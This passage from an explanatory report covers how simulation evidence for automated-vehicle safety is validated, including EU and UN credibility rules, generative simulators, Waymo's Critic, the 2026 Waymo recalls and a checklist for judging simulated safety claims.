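where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A case that looks safe can still have a substantial chance of failure if the prediction is uncertain, so it gets tested too. The method also keeps sampling from the ordinary range of cases, to avoid missing an isolated group of failures.

Researchers have combined importance sampling with control variates to test automated vehicles since at least 2022. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) warns against choosing tests with a single stand-in model of the vehicle, because the real vehicle may behave too differently from the model.

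Finding failures is easier than estimating their rate. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that corrects the simulated risk with results from the real system, then chooses scenes that look dangerous and differ from those already tested. The method found up to twice as many failures as other ways of choosing tests. In one experiment, a synthetic copy of a street dataset guided the search for perception failures in the real recordings. But the method picks scenes by fixed rules instead of drawing them with known probabilities, so there is no q(x) to divide by, and the developer can't turn the number of failures into a failure rate.

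### Estimating how often dangerous situations occur

For rare situations, p(x) may be unknown. Some researchers therefore simulate whole streams of traffic and count the crashes. *TeraSim* (2025) reports 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system. This is about 2,000 times the paper's figure for human drivers. The planner received the true positions of all objects, so the test left out perception errors. The crash rate also depends on how often the simulated drivers make mistakes.

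*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) sets the frequency of those mistakes from crash statistics. Each human error i, such as inattention, has a probability pᵢ and contributes to crashes of type k by an amount A_{k,i}. A program adjusts the probabilities until the predicted crash frequencies, Σᵢ A_{k,i}·pᵢ, are as close as possible to the real ones, then checks them in simulation and adjusts again. The method assumes that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. Even a perfect match would validate only the mix of crashes in human traffic, not whether the automated car responds to a careless driver in simulation as it would on the road.

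Ordinary driving data may not show how common large errors are, because very different distributions can fit the small ones. Under a normal distribution, an error more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million cases, while a distribution with a heavier tail can make it thousands of times more common. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated traffic using both types of distribution. The normal distribution consistently produced too few crashes, whereas a heavy-tailed power law produced crash rates in line with real data.

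A developer could also check whether simulated and real failure rates agree. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) illustrates this with 17 near misses in 500 real runs (3.4%) and 58 in 2,000 runs of an improved simulator (2.9%). But for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in 500 real runs, so the developer would learn very little from the comparison. The paper proposes a Bayesian version, in which the developer starts with a stated belief about the simulator's accuracy and updates it as results arrive. With so few real failures, the conclusion would depend heavily on that starting belief, so the developer would need to justify it with other evidence, such as tests of the simulator's physics.

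## Using simulated results in a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. One claim in it might be that a robotaxi avoids pedestrians who step out from between parked cars on streets with a 30 mph limit. The developer may support the claim with track tests, road data and simulation. A regulator or the developer's safety board has to decide how much weight to give the simulation results.

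The test miles that regulators require are too few to establish on their own that a vehicle is safe. Under California's rules of April 2026, a company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). An average human driver would have a 93% chance of covering all 100,000 miles without a reported injury, so a clean record over that distance is weak evidence of safety.

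### The EU's credibility rules

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets the conditions for approving the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Approval authorities, or the technical services that test vehicles for them, assess the driving system under the regulation's third annex. Part 4 of that annex deals with the "virtual toolchain", the programs a manufacturer uses for simulated tests. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking.

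As adopted in 2022, Part 4 breaks credibility down into five properties: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its code and data are sound, what skills its users need, and whether it suits the test in question. In practice, the manufacturer has to document:

- scope: the simulator's purpose, its assumptions and its known limits
- validation: a comparison with physical tests, using measures and thresholds that suit the purpose
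- uncertainty: how far errors in the inputs, the model's parameters and its structure could shift the results
- versions: a stored copy of every version that produced approval data, and a way to trace each result to its version
- staff: the experience of the people who build and use the simulator

The manufacturer must add a safety margin that matches the uncertainty estimate. Suppose a car has to stay 2.5 metres from a pedestrian, and paired tests show that simulated distances can be up to a metre too long. A simulated distance of 3 metres then wouldn't support the claim, and the manufacturer would need at least 3.5 metres.

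Part 4 sets no numerical threshold for accuracy. This is defensible, because an error of half a metre means something different at walking pace in a car park than on a motorway. But the manufacturer must then propose a threshold and the authority must judge whether it is strict enough, so two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same simulator.

### The UN regulation

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts WP.29, a forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries. In 2021, the forum presented a method for validating automated driving that combines simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after deployment.

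Drafters have since worked to turn that guidance into binding rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, records a July 2024 proposal to convert the UN's safety guidelines into provisions on the credibility of virtual testing. The UN's rules for driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, already have an annex on this that parallels Part 4.

WP.29 approved a regulation for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called it part of the first global regulations for such systems. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of the text as draft Regulation No. 185. The draft will be adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't become binding before late January 2027.

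WP.29 also prepared a parallel Global Technical Regulation (GTR). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the GTR requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test virtually, on a track and on real roads, write a safety case, and report on their vehicles after deployment. Draft guidance for both texts explains how to judge a simulator's credibility but, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, adds no obligations. The working group's next meeting, in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, has end-to-end driving systems on its agenda.

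### Fitting a generative simulator to the rules

The EU adopted Part 4 before DriveArena or GAIA-1 existed. The five properties in Part 4 don't rule out a simulator that generates its images, but a manufacturer would have to do some things differently to meet each requirement.

The simulator's stated scope should go no further than the measurements. NVIDIA's detector scores for OmniDreams cover vehicles and lanes, and its drift test stops at 20 seconds. A manufacturer relying on those figures alone couldn't claim credible results for pedestrians or for a two-minute drive. Text prompts make it easy to leave the scope by accident, since anyone can type "heavy snow" into a simulator validated only on dry roads. Having a program check every scene against the stated limits before the run would help. A failure outside those limits is still worth investigating, but a pass there shouldn't count towards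 approval.

Validation is hardest for the unusual scenes that make a generative simulator attractive. There may be no real recording of a cow on a motorway slip road, so the manufacturer has to argue from similar cases. It could stage a few unusual obstacles on a track, such as a dummy cow, a fallen ladder and an overturned trailer, and compare the car's responses there with its responses in simulation. If they match for every obstacle, that gives some support to the simulator's result for a loose horse. The safety case should state that this is an argument by analogy. The comparison must also use the policy submitted for approval, because different detectors can lose very different amounts of accuracy on the same simulated images.

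Random seeds complicate the error estimate. A seed is the number that fixes the random noise from which the model generates its images, and a policy may pass a scene with one seed and fail it with another. A policy that fails a scene with half of all seeds has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries, so a manufacturer can produce a perfect record by rerunning failed scenes with new seeds until the policy passes. The manufacturer should therefore choose the seeds in advance and report every run.

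A strong claim about a single scene also requires many seeds. If the policy passes with 20 different seeds, its chance of failure could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the chance is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. With the four-camera version of OmniDreams, that many runs of a 20-second scene would take about four hours on one GB300 chip, which is practical for a few critical scenes but not for a library of thousands.

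Running more seeds can't reveal an error that all the images share. If the model always draws pedestrians in clear, bright clothing, 299 passes show only that the policy stops for pedestrians of that kind. This is the structural uncertainty that Part 4 refers to, and paired tests are the best way to estimate it. A manufacturer could also train a second copy of the generator on a different sample of the data and see how many verdicts change, though the two copies can share an error.

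Version control is easier, provided that the manufacturer can keep its own copy of the model. This is possible with OmniDreams, because NVIDIA released the trained network, but not with a model that a supplier runs on its own servers and updates without notice. Besides the network, the manufacturer needs to archive the decoder, the number of denoising steps, the prompts, the first frames and the seeds. Even then, the same seed can give slightly different images on another type of chip because of rounding, and these differences can grow in closed loop. Storing the generated video therefore gives the safest record of what the policy received.

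A retrained simulator has to be validated again. The manufacturer can do this without repeating all the track tests if it has kept the release of the driving policy used in them. It runs that release in the retrained simulator and compares the verdicts with those from the track. If the simulator reproduces all of 20 real failures, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 86% of failures of that kind. Some of the track results should stay hidden from the team that trains the simulator, or the team may fit it to those 20 cases.

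Generated images make the requirement for competent staff harder to meet. An engineer can inspect the code of a hand-built simulator to see how it draws a traffic cone. With a generative model, someone has to know what was in the training data, whether the driving policy learned from the same recordings, and which objects the model tends to draw badly. A manufacturer that buys its simulator may have nobody who knows this, in which case it should get the information from the supplier in writing.

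### How Waymo says it uses simulation

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company uses closed-loop simulation to train and test its software on events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a car cutting across three lanes of a freeway. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient for this.

Waymo uses a separate AI system, the Waymo Critic, to detect bad driving both in simulation and on the road. It checks for safety, compliance with traffic law, smoothness and comfort, and passes the most complex cases to engineers. Waymo says the Critic examines millions of road miles a week and "tens of billions in simulation". The company built it partly so that the driving software would not be evaluating its own performance.

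The car also runs an independent program that compares every path the driving software proposes with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo therefore doesn't present simulation as sufficient by itself, which is consistent with the UN's approach of combining several methods.

Outsiders can check some of the results of this process, but very little of the process itself. They can compare Waymo's published crash figures with its reports to regulators and read its recall notices. They can't see which scenes a release had to pass, what the pass marks were, or how often the simulator missed a failure that later occurred on the road. Waymo also hasn't published paired results for the Waymo World Model, its generative simulator.

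The Critic's independence is also hard to judge. It is separate from the driving software, but the same company builds and tunes both. If the Critic doesn't recognize a row of cones as a closed lane, it will miss a car driving into that lane both in simulation and on the road, and the two records will appear to agree. A test with known violations, judged by people outside the company, would show how many the Critic misses.

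The most important question is how often the simulator reproduces failures that happened on the road, and Waymo probably has the data to answer it. For each serious road event that the Critic or a human finds, Waymo could rebuild the scene, run the same software release in the simulator, and record whether the failure happens again. If it published the share of failures reproduced once a year, outsiders would learn more than they do from the number of simulated miles.

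### The 2026 recalls

Waymo filed several recalls in 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall means a formal defect report followed by new software or operating limits. Each recall's vehicle count includes every car that ran the affected software, not only those that malfunctioned.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
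|---|---:|---|
| Flooded roads, May | 3,791 | Slowed for deep water but might not stop |
| Freeway construction zones, June | 3,871 | Entered construction zones and drove on at speed |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and kept driving |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flood case. On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places where faster roads had a higher risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA told it to describe that remedy in an amended report. Waymo left blank the field for the cause of the defect.

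The construction-zone failures came in clusters. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car in Phoenix on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for a closed ramp into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to help its cars recognize closures better. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The report attributes the defect to software that failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or did both.

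Waymo's June software update improved recognition of construction zones, made the car slow down when it might be in one, and changed the software's priorities. All Waymo's driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo vehicles were in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that three more Waymo vehicles drove into lanes marked as closed by cones three days later.

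California barred Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and was still working on a remedy in late November. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the November recall.

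Waymo released another fix in late 2025, a software update meant to stop its cars from driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights on. NHTSA is now examining whether the update worked, because most of the violations took place after Waymo announced it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### What went wrong before the cars reached the cones

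These failures happened on the road despite simulation on a very large scale. The flood and construction-zone reports don't mention simulation, so they don't explain why. Waymo may never have simulated such scenes. It may have simulated them and missed a failure because the scoring rules didn't count it, or because the simulated scene was easier than the real one. It may also have seen failures and judged them too rare to delay a release. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and only a simulated scene that was easier than the real one would be evidence of a sim-to-real gap.

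In the flood case, the car had detected the water, so a more realistic image of the flood might not have helped. The simulator would have needed to reproduce the car's decision to drive on and count it as a failure. A simulator that scores only collisions and departures from the road would pass a car that drove slowly into deep water. In February, two months before the incident, Waymo showed a demonstration video of a generated flood on a cul-de-sac, but the video doesn't show that Waymo tested this release on a flooded 40 mph road.

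The construction zones suggest that a set of test scenes can easily miss faults that appear only when hazards are combined. If the software enters a closed lane to avoid another hazard, testing the closure and the hazard separately won't reveal the fault. The developer has to test them together, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With 100 kinds of hazard, there are 4,950 pairs, even before varying the speed or the weather.

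Even a perfect simulator can miss a failure if it runs too few cases. Suppose, for illustration, that Waymo's cars had met 10,000 freeway closures in the autumn and driven into 11 of them. A test of 500 randomly chosen closures would have a 58% chance of finding no failure. The public records don't give the number of closures, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate the actual rate.

The 13 incidents in the construction-zone report happened on only three days. Cars running the same software will often make the same mistake at the same cones, so for estimating a failure rate, the incidents are closer to three independent events than to thirteen. The clustering does help with testing, since a faithful reconstruction of one site should reproduce the failure repeatedly.

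The recalls alone are also not a fair measure of Waymo's simulator, because they list only the failures that reached the road. Missing three faults would be a good result if simulation had caught 500 others before release, but a poor one if it had caught only four. To investigate the 18 May failure, Waymo could rebuild the site from its cars' recordings and run the software they had that day. If the simulated car also drove between the cones, the simulator could reproduce the failure, and the likely problem was the choice of scenes or the release decision. If it stayed out in repeated runs, the simulator was probably too easy. Reporting the result would add only a line to the recall report and would be very useful to everyone else.

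### A checklist for a simulated safety claim

Suppose a company announces that its new release has 40% fewer collisions in simulation. Someone deciding how much that should count can ask:

1. Which policy did the company test? The answer should name the release, the controller and the settings, and confirm that the same combination will run in the cars. A change to any of them after the test needs a reason why the result still holds.
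2. Which version of the simulator produced the result? For a generative simulator, the company should also say how many seeds it ran for each scene, whether it chose them in advance, and whether it has retrained the model since the last validation.
3. Where is the simulator valid? Look for limits on road type, weather, speed, kinds of road user and length of run, plus a limit on distance from the recorded path for a reconstruction. Then ask how many of the avoided collisions fall inside those limits.
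4. What counted as a failure? A car that drives into a closed lane or through floodwater without hitting anything can still look safe in a collision count.
5. How do simulated verdicts compare with real ones? The company should report all four combinations of pass and fail for matched tests that include some real failures, and explain how it chose the cases. The 40% may still help engineers to choose between releases, but it shouldn't go into the safety case as an estimate of real collisions.
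6. What has gone wrong on the road that the simulator didn't predict? A company with a large fleet should have a list, with the cause of each failure and whether the current simulator reproduces it. If the list is empty, it is worth asking how hard anyone looked.
7. Who ran the test? It matters who chose the scenes, whether the developers had seen them before, and whether the same company made both the policy and the simulator. An outside assessor who picks new scenes and reruns a sample of the old ones provides much stronger evidence than one who only reads the company's report.
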